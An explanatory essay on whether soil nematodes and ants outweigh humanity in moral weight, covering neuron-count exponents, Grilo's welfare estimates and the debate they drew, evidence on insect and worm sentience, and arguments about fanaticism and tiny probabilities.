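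With b = 1, the result also depends on the probability of sentience. Nematodes have about 190 times as many neurons as humanity, so they match humanity's expected weight if each has about a 0.5 percent probability of being sentient. Duffy gives *C. elegans* a median probability of 0.4 percent and a mean of 6.8 percent. Expected weight uses the mean, which would make nematodes count for about 13 times as much as humanity, while the median would make them count for about three-quarters as much. Both figures are estimates that began with the judgement of three researchers, whose mean was 7.8 percent, and the evidence on traits changed that only slightly. For ants, Duffy's mean of 30 percent gives a total weight about five times humanity's.

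A lower probability of sentience also lowers the break-even exponent, just as a smaller population does. For nematodes, the exponent falls from 1.27 to 1.13 if the probability is 6.8 percent, and to 0.91 if it is 0.1 percent. So someone who takes weight to be proportional to neuron count can reject the conclusion for nematodes by thinking them very unlikely to be sentient, but someone who prefers b = 0.5 would need a probability below about 1 in 3 million. The size of a full welfare estimate depends on whether the animals' lives are good or bad. In Grilo's estimate, which includes this, humans also overtake soil animals at an exponent of about 1.25.

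### Lower moral status

Some people accept that an ant can suffer but think its suffering counts for less because of the kind of being it is. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that animals have a lower moral status than people, so the same amount of welfare matters less in an animal. On his view, if hitting a human and hitting a raccoon caused equal pain, hitting the human would still be worse. Rethink Priorities considers such views very hard to defend, but agrees that anyone who holds one should discount its estimates. In the calculation, status is another finite multiplier. Suppose a nematode's status is one-thousandth of a human's. With b = 1, the nematodes' total falls from 190 times humanity's to about a fifth of it, which reverses the result. With b = 0.5, it falls from 3.2 million times to 3,200 times, so the nematodes still outweigh humanity. Reversing the result at b = 0.5 would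 require a status below 1 in 3.2 million. The claim that no number of animals could ever make up for their low status is different, because it denies that welfare adds up across species.

### Zero weight below a threshold

If a single system has any positive weight, however small, a large enough population of such systems can outweigh humanity. It is reasonable to think that some systems have a weight of exactly zero, since Shriver notes that every cognitive capacity needs a minimum number of neurons. If feeling requires a capacity that a nematode's 302 neurons cannot support, no number of nematodes would matter.

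The difficulty is where to put the threshold. Tomasik objects that if every animal above it had equal weight, an animal just over the line would count as much as a human, and one with a few neurons fewer would count for nothing. A rule can avoid this jump if weight starts at zero at the threshold and rises gradually from there. But a threshold low enough to be plausible may exclude too few animals. Grilo calculates that soil animals would still dominate if every animal with fewer neurons than a shrimp counted for nothing, because ants and termites would remain. With b = 1, those two groups alone have 32 times as many neurons as humanity. A threshold of a million neurons would exclude ants, termites and most other insects. But there are about 10^15 wild fish, which have 14 times as many neurons as humanity at 10 million each, or 1.4 times as many at Vinding's lower figure of a million each.

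A threshold could also depend on how a nervous system works rather than how large it is. Vinding notes that nematodes have a ring of nerve tissue quite unlike an insect's brain and lack certain sodium channels that seem critical to pain signals in other animals. These are reasons to treat nematodes and insects differently without choosing a minimum size. Vinding takes them as reasons to be less confident that nematodes feel pain, not as proof that they don't. The nematode *C. elegans* can learn by association, and morphine changes how quickly it reacts to heat.

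A threshold is most plausible as a claim about which animals are sentient at all. It is much harder to defend the claim that an animal can be in pain but that its pain has a weight of exactly zero. Someone who is unsure where sentience begins has to use the animal's expected weight, not zero. If the nematodes' total would otherwise be 190 times humanity's, a person would have to be more than 99.5 percent sure that nematodes fall below the threshold for their expected total to be less than humanity's. With b = 0.5, the person would have to be more than 99.9999 percent sure.

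## An estimate for soil animals

Total moral weight measures how much a population counts. To tell whether its members live well or badly, one also has to estimate their average welfare. Vasco Grilo did this for soil animals in June 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible. His post is the fullest numerical version of the argument. He concluded that the yearly welfare of soil nematodes is negative and about 306,000 times as large in magnitude as humanity's.

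He multiplied three numbers:

total welfare per year = number alive × welfare range × average welfare

Average welfare is expressed as a fraction of that of a fully healthy animal of the same species, and it is negative if suffering outweighs happiness. For nematodes the product is 4.89 × 10^20 × 6.68 × 10^-6 × (−0.67), or −2.19 × 10^15 QALYs (quality-adjusted life years), where one QALY is a year of human life in full health. Humanity's total is 8.09 billion people times 0.885, or 7.16 billion QALYs. Grilo got 0.885 by subtracting from 1 the 0.115 years that the average person lost to disability in 2021. On these figures, a year of one nematode's life is about as bad as 2 minutes and 20 seconds of healthy human life is good.

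### Where the inputs come from

The number of nematodes is van den Hoogen and colleagues' figure of 4.4 × 10^20 divided by 0.9, because Stefan Geisen, who co-wrote the study, told Grilo he guessed it covered about 90 percent of all soil nematodes.

Rethink Priorities had published no welfare range for nematodes, so Grilo extrapolated from its values for larger animals, the lowest of which was the silkworm's 0.002. He fitted a power curve and a logarithmic curve to the relation between neurons and welfare range. The power curve is the same kind of rule as the neuron exponent. The logarithmic curve is ln(1 + cN), where N is the number of neurons and c is 2 × 10^-11. For small brains it is almost a straight line, so halving the number of neurons roughly halves the welfare range.

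He then scaled both curves to pass through the silkworm, which Rethink Priorities credits with 860,000 neurons. According to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, the most common soil nematode is a newly hatched *C. elegans* with 240 neurons, or 0.028 percent of the silkworm's number. The power curve gives this worm 7.5 percent of the silkworm's welfare range, or 1.5 × 10^-4, which corresponds to a neuron exponent of about 0.32. The logarithmic curve gives it 0.028 percent, or 5.6 × 10^-7. Grilo combined the two with a geometric mean, an average that multiplies values instead of adding them, and gave more weight to the curve that fit the larger animals better. The result was 6.68 × 10^-6.

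The average welfare also came from Gemini. Grilo asked it for the welfare of a random wild animal as a fraction of a healthy one's, giving his own estimates for chickens and humans as examples. Its estimates were −67 percent for nematodes, −44 percent for mites and −38 percent for springtails. He had first tried a chatbot from the Welfare Footprint Institute, which estimates how long animals spend in pain of different intensities. In that chatbot's output, every *C. elegans* died in its first larval stage, which would mean the species was extinct. In 2018, three researchers working on charity selection estimated −42 percent for a generic "wild bug".

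Grilo put the chance that nematodes' lives are negative at only 58.7 percent. He used a bell curve centered on −67 percent, with its 5th and 95th percentiles 500 points below and above that. The result depends heavily on the width he chose. With a margin of 100 points, it would be about 86 percent. He called these distributions very tentative and wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the animals had positive lives.

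Other soil animals add less to the total. The estimated welfare of mites was −14,200 times humanity's, and that of springtails was −10,600 times. In a later comment, Grilo estimated about −35,000 times for ants because he gave each ant a far larger welfare range than a mite.

### How much the total depends on the welfare range

The table keeps Grilo's count and his −67 percent, and changes only the nematode's welfare range.

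| Source of the welfare range | Welfare range | Size of nematodes' total, relative to humanity's |
|---|---|---|
| Power curve alone | 1.5 × 10^-4 | 6.9 million times |
| Ordinary average of the two curves | 7.5 × 10^-5 | 3.4 million times |
| Grilo's weighted geometric mean | 6.68 × 10^-6 | 306,000 times |
| Logarithmic curve alone | 5.6 × 10^-7 | 25,500 times |
| Logarithmic curve, not scaled to the silkworm | 4.8 × 10^-9 | 220 times |
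| Break-even | 2.2 × 10^-11 | 1 |

The choice between the two curves changes the total by a factor of about 270. A curve's fit to chickens and bees is weak evidence of whether it is right for a worm with a few hundred neurons.

Scaling the logarithmic curve to the silkworm has a similar effect. The fitted curve gives a silkworm a welfare range of 0.000017, while Rethink Priorities gives it 0.002, so Grilo raised the whole curve by a factor of about 116. Without that step, nematodes would have 220 times humanity's total, close to the 190 times from weighting animals by neuron count. Most of the difference between 220 and 306,000 therefore comes from relying on the silkworm's score. Grilo also suspected that the silkworm's neuron count was too high, since it is almost as large as a bee's, and a lower count would raise the nematode's welfare range further.

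Even the lowest of these totals is far larger than humanity's. If average welfare were −0.67 percent instead of −67 percent, Grilo's total would still be about 3,000 times humanity's. But if the true figure were +67 percent, soil nematodes' total welfare would be positive, at 306,000 times humanity's, and having fewer of them would be a loss.

### Whether the method extends to nematodes

Grilo (July 2025) argued in *Debate* that organisations which rely on Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges should take soil nematodes, mites and springtails into account, or explain why they don't. Bob Fischer and Laura Duffy, who worked on those welfare ranges, replied underneath.

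Fischer wrote that the team had built its models to compare animals with good existing evidence of sentience, and that nobody should apply them to animals whose sentience falls below some threshold of plausibility. Duffy added that the method doesn't suit organisms without a complex brain or nervous system. She also rejected the 6.8 percent probability of sentience for *C. elegans*, which had come largely from her own off-the-cuff reading of "probably not sentient" as 10 to 35 percent. The other people consulted had given figures under 1 or 2 percent.

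This matters to Grilo's estimate because he did not separately judge whether nematodes are sentient. He scaled down a silkworm value that already included Rethink Priorities' 8.2 percent probability that silkworms are sentient. He asked Fischer why the method should apply to silkworms, at 8.2 percent, but not to nematodes, at 6.8 percent. Duffy's correction is a partial answer. If the nematode's probability is really 0.5 percent, and the power and logarithmic curves describe only the welfare of sentient animals, Grilo's total falls by a factor of about 16, to some 19,000 times humanity's.

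Fischer himself used 0.5 percent in an example meant to show that the method doesn't guarantee high scores for simple creatures. He supposed that nematodes "likely" had five of 80 traits, each at a probability of 87.5 percent, and arrived at a welfare range of 0.00027. Grilo replied that this was about 42 times his own estimate. With Fischer's figure, nematodes' total would be over 12 million times humanity's. Duffy answered that the number was only an illustration, and is high only for someone willing to multiply very small numbers by very big ones and act on the result.

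The exchange also brought out a weakness in the silkworm score. Nick Laing, a commenter, had argued that any creature which avoids harmful things gets a fairly high score, and Grilo agreed. In one of the team's models, a single trait that reviewers consider probably absent still adds at least 0.0034 to the welfare range an animal has if it is sentient, and this would hold even for a bacterium. Duffy pointed out that the team made few such "probably absent" judgements, and that its other models and its treatment of unknown traits lower the scores. But a scoring system with a floor is still a poor basis for extrapolating to simpler animals, because the floor affects the lowest scores most, and Grilo scaled both his curves to the lowest score.

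Joey Savoie, who runs the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, had a more general objection. He told Grilo that he doesn't change his mind based on cost-effectiveness estimates below a certain level of robustness, and that these fell below it. He cited an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that one should combine an uncertain estimate with one's prior expectation instead of taking it literally. Grilo accepted the principle but replied that the less certain one's prior is, the more a new estimate should move it, and he thinks any reasonable prior about soil animals is very uncertain. This reply is sound for someone who starts out unsure about nematodes, but it has little force against someone like Duffy, who has given reasons for thinking that the estimate doesn't measure anything.

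### Whether nematodes' lives are bad

Toby Crisford, another commenter, entered Grilo's prompt into ChatGPT and got positive values for all three kinds of animal. He thought a method was self-refuting if its advice could swing between "destroy all nature" and "destroy all humans" with each new piece of evidence. Grilo replied that he put little trust in anyone's guess about the sign, including Gemini's, and relied on his impression that most people who work on wild animal welfare would guess it was negative. He also said he was recommending small changes in the amount of farmland, and that killing all wild animals or all humans was not a real option.

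As Grilo says, any negative value that isn't close to zero would lead him to similar conclusions, but Crisford's answers were positive. Estimates from two language models that differ in sign are little better than no evidence. The agreement with the 2018 figure for a "wild bug" adds little, since that figure was also a guess.

Grilo looked for biological evidence on whether nematodes' lives are good or bad. Reviews of *C. elegans* in the wild describe fungi that trap the worms and pierce their bodies, mites and other nematodes that eat them, and parasites that multiply in their intestines. Marcus Abramovitch objected that death takes up little of most animals' lives, that animals struggle to stay alive, and that they don't seem to kill themselves. Grilo answered only the last point, saying that the absence of suicide is not compelling evidence of a good life. He estimated that 6.4 percent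 of humans have lives with more suffering than happiness, while only about 0.009 percent died by suicide in 2021. Another commenter pointed out that nematodes also host microbes that help them grow and resist disease, so a list of their parasites and predators is one-sided. None of this evidence can settle the question, because it doesn't show how strongly a worm feels anything, or how a few minutes of being eaten compare with days of feeding.

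### From nematodes to farmland

Grilo's practical conclusions depend on how much land people farm, because farmland holds a different number of soil animals than the land it replaces. He estimated 2.99 million soil animals per square metre in tropical savanna and 1.26 million in cropland. If these animals' lives are bad, turning a square metre of savanna into cropland prevents about 8.15 QALYs' worth of suffering each year, 93 percent of it among nematodes.

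GiveWell's recommended charities, which save lives in poor countries, are an example. Grilo assumed that a donation of about $4,130 saves 65 years of human life, so one dollar saves 0.0157 years. Low-income countries have about 8,700 square metres of farmland per person, so the dollar leads to about 137 more square metres of farmland for a year. At 8.15 QALYs per square metre per year, this gives roughly 1,100 QALYs for soil animals. By his estimate, the same dollar gives people 0.0123 QALYs, so the benefit to soil animals is about 90,000 times as large.

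The same reasoning applies to projects for farmed animals. In Grilo's July figures, campaigns to move hens out of cages benefit soil animals 28 times as much as they benefit hens, because cage-free hens need more feed, which takes more land to grow. School Plates, a British programme that replaces meat in school and university meals, harms soil animals about 5,400 times as much as it helps farmed animals. He concluded that eating less meat probably does harm and that buying beef does good, since beef needs far more land than other foods. Grilo still kept to the plant-based diet he had followed for six years, because it costs less and he reasoned that donating the savings would do more good than the extra farmland from eating beef.

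These conclusions also depend on farmland having fewer soil animals than the land it replaces, which is uncertain. Grilo had no measurements of nematodes per square metre for each type of land, so for every type he multiplied the number of mites and springtails by 51.5, the global ratio of nematodes to those animals. An ecologist found it odd that his figures gave cropland more soil animals than pasture, since ploughing and insecticides ought to kill many of them. The ecologist also noted that less demand for meat might let forest return instead of grassland. Grilo agreed that the model should cover a mix of cropland and pasture replacing a mix of habitats.

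He later found field evidence that weakened his case. Li and colleagues (2022) and a meta-analysis by Pothula and colleagues (2019) compared nematode numbers across types of land, and neither clearly showed that farmland had fewer nematodes than natural habitat. Suppose someone is 70 percent sure that farmland reduces the number of soil nematodes and accepts Grilo's 58.7 percent chance that their lives are bad. If the two questions are independent, the chance that more farmland is good for nematodes is only about 53 percent. If farmland is as likely to raise nematode numbers as to lower them, the chance is exactly 50 percent.

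The estimate also leaves out sea animals and microbes. Counting the nematodes in the sea would roughly double the total number of nematodes, and the sea holds about ten times as many arthropods as the soil. Grilo guessed that including these animals wouldn't reverse his conclusions. He suspected that effects on microbes might be larger than effects on animals, since bacteria deep underground outnumber nematodes by about a billion to one. He expected both effects to go in the same direction, because land with fewer soil animals tends to have fewer bacteria too, and he speculated that bacteria's lives are also bad.

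### Later versions

In August 2025 Grilo replaced the two curves with a single neuron exponent, after Fischer told him that Rethink Priorities now endorsed only the estimates in its book. The book's figures fit an exponent of about 0.19, but Grilo preferred 0.5, which gives small animals less weight. He also replaced Gemini's values for average welfare with −25 percent for all soil animals. These changes put a nematode's year at −1.31 × 10^-5 QALYs, about three times as bad as in June. Using the June count, the nematodes' total is nearly 900,000 times humanity's.

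He tested how the comparison with farmed animals and people changes with the exponent. The table shows how many times larger the benefit to soil animals is than the benefit to the intended beneficiaries.

| Neuron exponent | Cage-free campaigns for hens | GiveWell's recommended charities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 77,800 times | 263 million times |
| 0.5 | 1,150 times | 610,000 times |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 41.5 times |

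If an animal's weight is proportional to its neuron count (an exponent of 1), the benefits to soil animals and to hens are about equal. Grilo considers exponents up to 1 plausible, so he concluded that soil animals dominate across that range.

He also calculated what happens if animals with fewer neurons than a shrimp don't count, which leaves ants and termites. At an exponent of 0.19, cage-free campaigns then harm soil animals about 20 times as much as they help hens, because his land-use figures imply more termites on the new farmland. Someone who changes their mind about whether nematodes count may therefore have to change their mind about cage-free campaigns too, even if every other number stays the same.

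Grilo still recommended beef in an October 2025 post. By his figures, producing a kilogram leads to 1.39 billion fewer years of soil-animal life and only three more days of cow life. But in the discussion under the post, he said he was now very uncertain whether more farmland meant fewer soil animals, and that he recommended only research on their welfare.

The following month, in *Prioritise soil animals over farmed invertebrates*, Grilo (2025) based his case on ants and termites. He calculated that the soil holds 652,000 times as many of them as there are farmed shrimp, and argued that each one's welfare shouldn't differ much from a farmed invertebrate's. This avoids the long extrapolation from silkworms to nematodes, since ants and termites have more neurons than the smallest animals in Rethink Priorities' book. Whether their welfare is positive or negative is as uncertain as before.

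In December, Grilo (2025) suggested in *What would you do to increase the welfare of sentient soil animals* that Rethink Priorities extend its table of welfare ranges to soil animals and some microbes. Henry Howard, a commenter, had asked what research could show whether soil microbes are sentient or have good lives. He called both questions "completely unanswerable" and said he wouldn't know where to begin even with a billion dollars. Grilo's proposal also faces Duffy's objection that very simple organisms may need a quite different method.

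Grilo had not gone back to favouring farmland by April 2026, when he last edited *Soil invertebrates*, an EA Forum page that collects posts on the subject. He favours research over the changes in land use that look most cost-effective, because the page lists three large uncertainties: how intense these animals' experiences are, whether their welfare is positive or negative, and what makes their populations grow or shrink. The page also lists posts from March and April 2026 in which he asks whether chicken welfare reforms, fertility control for rodents and bird-safe glass affect soil ants, termites or other arthropods more than the animals they are meant to help.

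## Small probabilities of sentience

Grilo applied an estimated 8.2 percent chance of sentience for silkworms to worms with a few hundred neurons. Biologists know a good deal about what insects and nematodes can do, but how relevant this is to whether they feel anything depends on which theory of consciousness is right.

### Evidence from insects

In *Converging on Precautions* and later chapters of *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch reviews the experiments and proposes a way to act on them. He argues that an animal could ignore an injury and still suffer from something else, such as heat. He makes this point in reply to people who dismiss insect pain because insects go on feeding and mating after terrible injuries. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues gave bumblebees a choice of heated pads, each with sugar water of a different strength. The bees accepted hotter pads where they expected sweeter sugar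 water, so they seemed to weigh heat against sweetness before they chose. Gibbons, Birch and others then looked for eight markers of pain in the six most studied orders of insects. They found substantial evidence, but also large gaps where nobody had run the tests.

Bees and fruit flies also show something like pessimism. Researchers teach an animal that one colour means a reward and another a punishment, then show it a colour in between. Stressed animals are less likely to approach it. Biologists often treat this behaviour in mammals and birds as a sign of mood. Elizabeth Paul and colleagues point out that finding it in insects raises the question of whether it involves conscious feeling in any animal.

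In humans, some kinds of learning seem to need awareness, such as learning that one event predicts another after a short gap. In 2022 Dhruv Grover and colleagues showed that fruit flies can learn this way from things they see, and that a distraction during the gap disrupts the learning. Nobody has yet shown that flies time their response as mammals do when they blink just before a puff of air.

The argument that covers the most species is anatomical. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue that a region of the insect brain called the central complex models the animal's body moving through space and takes its needs into account, much as the midbrain does in vertebrates. On Bjorn Merker's theory, that midbrain system is enough for sentience. Insects would then be sentient too, provided what matters is the general kind of computation and not the details of the wiring. Many researchers reject that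 condition.

This argument matters for the population totals because most of the behavioural evidence comes from bees and fruit flies, while ants and termites are abundant in soil. All adult insects have a central complex that differs little between species, but larvae do not have a fully developed one. The argument also does not cover mites and springtails, which make up most soil arthropods.

### Evidence from *C. elegans*

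About 185 of the worm's 302 neurons form a ring in its head, which researchers increasingly call a brain. The ring combines information from several senses, and the worm learns and has a cycle of sleep and waking. The worm also appears to weigh risk against reward. To reach an attractive smell, it will cross a strip that could dry it out, but only if it is hungry enough.

Researchers have found that this happens because hunger makes the worm less sensitive to dryness, most likely through a single connection between two neurons. The worm doesn't need to represent the food or the danger. *What if worms were sentient?* (2023) describes a similar case, in which two sensory neurons and three others are enough to adjust the response to an unpleasant smell according to hunger. The human spinal cord and retina contain similar circuits, and neither is necessary or sufficient for experience. The paper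 concludes that such trade-offs are not a criterion for experience in worms.

Simple learning is weak evidence too. Even a single neuron taken from a sea slug will fire more often after a reward signal.

The philosopher Liz Irvine has argued that *C. elegans* meets many of the criteria that Birch and his colleagues use for pain. She assumes that the worm is not conscious, so she treats this as a problem for the criteria. Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* summarises the opposite response, which is to assume that every animal is conscious and build a theory from there. In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, Brown and Birch (2025) list the worm's behaviour among critics' objections to this kind of evidence.

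In response, Birch applies the criteria more strictly, so that a trade-off counts only if the animal represents its options and compares them. Bees choosing a pad in advance seem to do this, and the worm does not. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it doesn't show that bees feel anything. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that a chess program also weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position, and it may do so without any experience.

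### Birch's categories

Birch works from five positions on what sentience requires rather than assigning probabilities. He thinks everyone should accept all five as realistic possibilities. The most restrictive limits sentience to animals with brain mechanisms found only in primates. The most inclusive allows sentience in any brain that does what the vertebrate midbrain does, including an insect's. He sets aside views outside this range when serious decisions are at stake.

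A system is a *sentience candidate* if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient and enough evidence to design precautions, as with adult insects. An *investigation priority*, such as a nematode, does not meet this standard but plausibly could after further research, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

Insect larvae, spiders and snails are also investigation priorities, while plants and single-celled organisms are neither sentience candidates nor investigation priorities. Birch describes including all adult insects as candidates as a judgement call. Another panel of experts might include only bees and fruit flies and move the other insects down to investigation priorities. Including all insects raises the number of candidate species at least twentyfold, since there are about 45,000 vertebrate species and at least a million insect species.

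The categories depend on the state of the evidence as well as the chance of sentience. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that some investigation priorities might be just as sentient as the candidates but less studied. That may be true of spiders, but lack of study is a weaker explanation for the classification of *C. elegans*, which biologists have studied in great detail.

### Pascal's bugging

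Sebo thinks the hardest test for utilitarians comes from beings with far less than a 10 percent chance of sentience. He suggests imagining a chance of more than 0.000001 percent, or 1 in 100 million. At exactly that chance, soil nematodes would together match humanity in expected moral weight if each had 1/540 of a human's weight when sentient. Bacteria would need only about 1 in 1.2 trillion. Someone who multiplies probabilities by weights might have to prioritize bacteria over humanity while being almost certain that bacteria feel nothing.

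The name Pascal's bugging comes from Pascal's mugging, a puzzle named by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Sebo's version, a stranger asks for $10 today and promises to invest it and return $20 tomorrow. You doubt him and refuse. He then promises larger and larger sums. If your trust never reaches zero and the sums grow faster than it shrinks, the expected payoff eventually exceeds $10 and you ought to hand over the money.

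In the mugging, the enormous payoff probably doesn't exist, whereas nematodes certainly exist and only their sentience is in doubt. The stranger has a motive to lie and can name any sum he likes, so a larger promise is a reason to trust him less. Researchers counted nematodes in soil samples for other purposes, and a high count gives no reason to think a worm less likely to be sentient. This makes the bugging harder to dismiss than the mugging, but the number of worms is limited, so nobody can keep raising it until the calculation gives the answer they want.

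The two kinds of doubt can combine. Sebo imagines an action with a tiny chance of causing a vast number of microbes to exist in the distant future, each with a tiny chance of being sentient.

One could avoid the conclusion that these systems outweigh humanity by setting their probability of sentience at exactly zero, but Sebo considers this rash, given how little anyone can know about other minds. He finds it more plausible that the probabilities and weights are so low that the total stays small. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Should we widen our moral circles to include animals, insects, and AIs?* (2024), he said he wants to allow at least a 1 percent chance that he sets the bar for moral standing too high, and he took this as a reason to give minimal consideration to beings that might matter.

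### One fact shared by every nematode

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that nematodes are sentient, and that if they are, each has 1/10,000 of a human's weight. Each worm's expected weight is then 1 in 100 million of a human's. The total for all 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes is 4.4 × 10^12, about 540 times humanity's. This example treats the weight as fixed, though it is as uncertain as the probability.

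That total is an average of two possibilities. There is a 99.99 percent chance that nematodes aren't sentient, in which case their total is zero. If they are sentient, their total is about 5.4 million times humanity's.

The doubt about nematodes is mainly about whether a nervous system with a few hundred neurons can feel anything, and the answer is probably the same for nearly all of them. Counting more worms therefore raises the stakes if they are sentient, but doesn't make it more likely that they are. Such large numbers would make the average reliable, as they do for an insurance company with many customers, if each worm had its own independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being sentient. About 4.4 × 10^16 worms would then be sentient, give or take a few hundred million, and the total would almost certainly be very close to 540 times humanity's.

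Some of the uncertainty may not be shared across nematode species, since sentience might depend on a feature that only some of them have. But on most of the theories in dispute, either all of them are sentient or none are. Repeating the gamble doesn't help either, because a charity that funds a thousand nematode projects still has a 99.99 percent chance of doing no good for any nematode.

Both cases have the same expected value, 540 times humanity's. Someone who thinks the difference between them matters needs a rule that also accounts for risk.

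### The case for fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that any probability of a large enough value, however small, is better than a certain moderate good. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends it in his 2022 paper *In Defense of Fanaticism*. His simplest argument starts from the premise that it is worth accepting a slightly lower probability in exchange for a much larger value.

1. Take a sure good, such as saving ten lives.
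2. A slightly smaller chance of a much larger good is better. For example, a 99 percent chance of saving a thousand lives is better than saving ten for certain.
3. The same is true at every level. Whatever the chance and the prize, some larger prize makes up for cutting the chance by one percent of itself.
4. Repeat the trade. After 917 rounds, the chance is below 1 in 10,000.
5. If each gamble is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first. So a chance below 1 in 10,000 of saving some enormous number of lives is better than saving ten for certain.

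With enough rounds, the chance can be made as small as one likes. Anyone who rejects the argument must either hold that at some point no prize, however large, could make up for losing one percent of the chance, or deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next.

Wilkinson adds three more problems with rejecting fanaticism. Anyone who rejects it must have verdicts that either change when every prize grows in the same proportion or swing sharply with tiny differences in probability. Their verdicts may also depend on their beliefs about distant events that the choice can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Finally, they may have to reject a gamble while knowing they would favour it if they learned more, whatever they learned.

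Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a similar difficulty in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9 percent chance of giving ten years. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has only about a 1 in 5 × 10^21 chance of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

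Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such choices has one of three unattractive features. Reckless theories recommend making every swap in the series. Timid theories allow someone to pass up any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On the remaining theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas discuss problems with all three.

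Later work has weakened part of the case for recklessness. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell examines Wilkinson's argument from learning more and a related argument by Beckstead and Thomas about dependence on distant events. He finds that the general principles behind both are inconsistent with fanaticism, although narrower versions of those principles can still support it. His findings do not undermine the argument from small trades.

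Fanaticism implies only that, for any nonzero chance of sentience, some number of nematodes would outweigh humanity. To conclude that 4.4 × 10^20 is enough, one also has to accept that halving the chance of sentience is exactly as bad as halving the value at stake.

### The case for ignoring small chances

The obvious alternative is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. This avoids Pascal's mugging and fits how people usually behave. Birch defends a similar policy on practical grounds. Countless theories of sentience have a very low probability, and their practical implications differ so much that considering them all would make serious discussion impossible. For example, one can speculate that a person's living tissue still feels after the brain has died. Birch argues that courts are right to give this no weight, which allows doctors to save lives with organs from brain-dead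 donors.

Birch also insists that a theory needs positive evidence. Based on neuron counts alone, one would expect human consciousness to arise in the cerebellum, which has 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion. People born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements, but their thinking can develop normally.

However, a numerical cut-off is hard to justify. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 will die within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton's cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, 200 billion times smaller. In the example, the nematodes' chance of sentience is exactly at Buffon's cut-off and far above Monton's. Under Buffon's rule, a tiny decrease in that estimate would reduce their total from 540 times humanity's to zero.

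The result also depends on how one groups the outcomes. The chance of a fatal crash on any one drive is far below 1 in 10,000, so someone who considers each drive separately would never wear a seat belt, even though the chance over a lifetime of driving is much higher. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 1,000 and nematodes have a 1 percent chance of being sentient, which is high enough to count. If a sentient nematode could have any of twenty equally likely moral weights, each weight has a 1 in 2,000 chance. Someone who considers each weight separately will ignore all of them and conclude that nematodes count for nothing.

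One repair is to rank all the outcomes from worst to best and ignore only a small share of the probability at each end, so that dividing an outcome into finer parts no longer changes the answer. Petra Kosonen, a philosopher who has studied several versions of discounting, argues that they still have a serious problem, because a person who ignores small probabilities can accept a series of trades that each look reasonable and end up with a sure loss.

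### Three policies compared

The figures above can be applied to soil nematodes, and Duffy's 30 percent chance of sentience to soil ants. Giving a sentient ant the same weight as a sentient nematode, 1/10,000, is cautious because an ant has about 800 times as many neurons.

| Policy | Soil nematodes | Soil ants |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by the probability | 540 times humanity's total | 185 times humanity's total |
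| Birch's threshold with proportionate precautions | Research first | Precautions, but no summed total |
| Aversion to making no difference (probability squared) | 1/18 of humanity's total | 56 times humanity's total |

Both groups still outweigh humanity when their totals are multiplied by the probability that they are sentient. With this weight, humanity would outweigh nematodes only if the probability that nematodes are sentient were below about 1 in 5.4 million. But with weights proportional to neuron counts, the threshold is about 0.5 percent.

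Under Birch's policy, neither group dominates. For sentience candidates, he asks people to take steps proportionate to the risk of causing suffering, with panels of ordinary citizens deciding what is proportionate. He doubts that they would approve a ban on driving or pesticides, but they might approve welfare standards for insect farms. Even if evidence made dust mites candidates, there might be no proportionate way to help them. For nematodes, the first step is more research. Shriver, in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, also recommends a precautionary approach to giving animals basic protections.

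The threshold alone would not keep insects from dominating. Someone who used it only to decide which animals to include, and then added up their expected weights, would exclude nematodes but still find that ants outweigh humanity. The test of proportionality prevents this, since it gives no fixed role to numbers. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that precaution doesn't determine which error to be most careful about. In their trolley case, one cautious person would save the neighbour and another would save the ten million ants. They also find it hard to imagine citizens' panels acting boldly against entrenched human interests, so the policy may protect human priority partly through the choice of who decides.

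People who are averse to making no difference give extra weight to the probability that an action achieves something. *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, a Rethink Priorities study by Clatterbuck, compares two projects of similar cost. One would slightly reduce the suffering of 100 million farmed shrimp, which would be worth a million units if shrimp are sentient, and the study puts the probability of that at 10 percent. The other would certainly provide 40,000 units of benefit to a thousand people. The shrimp project has the higher expected value, at 100,000 units. But someone averse to making no difference might square the probability of success, which would reduce the shrimp project's score to 10,000 and rank it below the project for people.

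Squaring has the same effect on nematodes in the table, but the result is sensitive to their chance of sentience. At 0.5 percent, they would again outweigh humanity, about 140 times over, and the break-even chance is roughly 1 in 2,300. Someone who squares probabilities is still a fanatic in Wilkinson's sense, because about eighteen times as many nematodes would restore the original verdict even at 1 in 10,000. Ants keep their lead more easily because they are much more likely to be sentient. Their total falls to 1.6 times humanity's if they are weighted by neuron count, and a stronger aversion to small probabilities, such as cubing them, would then put humanity ahead.

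Another form of risk aversion favours the animals. Someone who most wants to avoid the worst outcome will worry that shrimp are suffering in enormous numbers. Using one common formula, Clatterbuck finds that the shrimp project's lead over the human one grows from 60,000 to 150,000 units. The same formula would roughly double the importance of nematodes in the example if their lives are bad. A third form, a dislike of acting on unknown probabilities, favours small animals less. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* notes that the probabilities of sentience for the most abundant wild animals are both vague and low. In a commentary on Birch's book, Zuradzki asks for a clearer distinction between these forms of risk aversion, since they lead to different policies.

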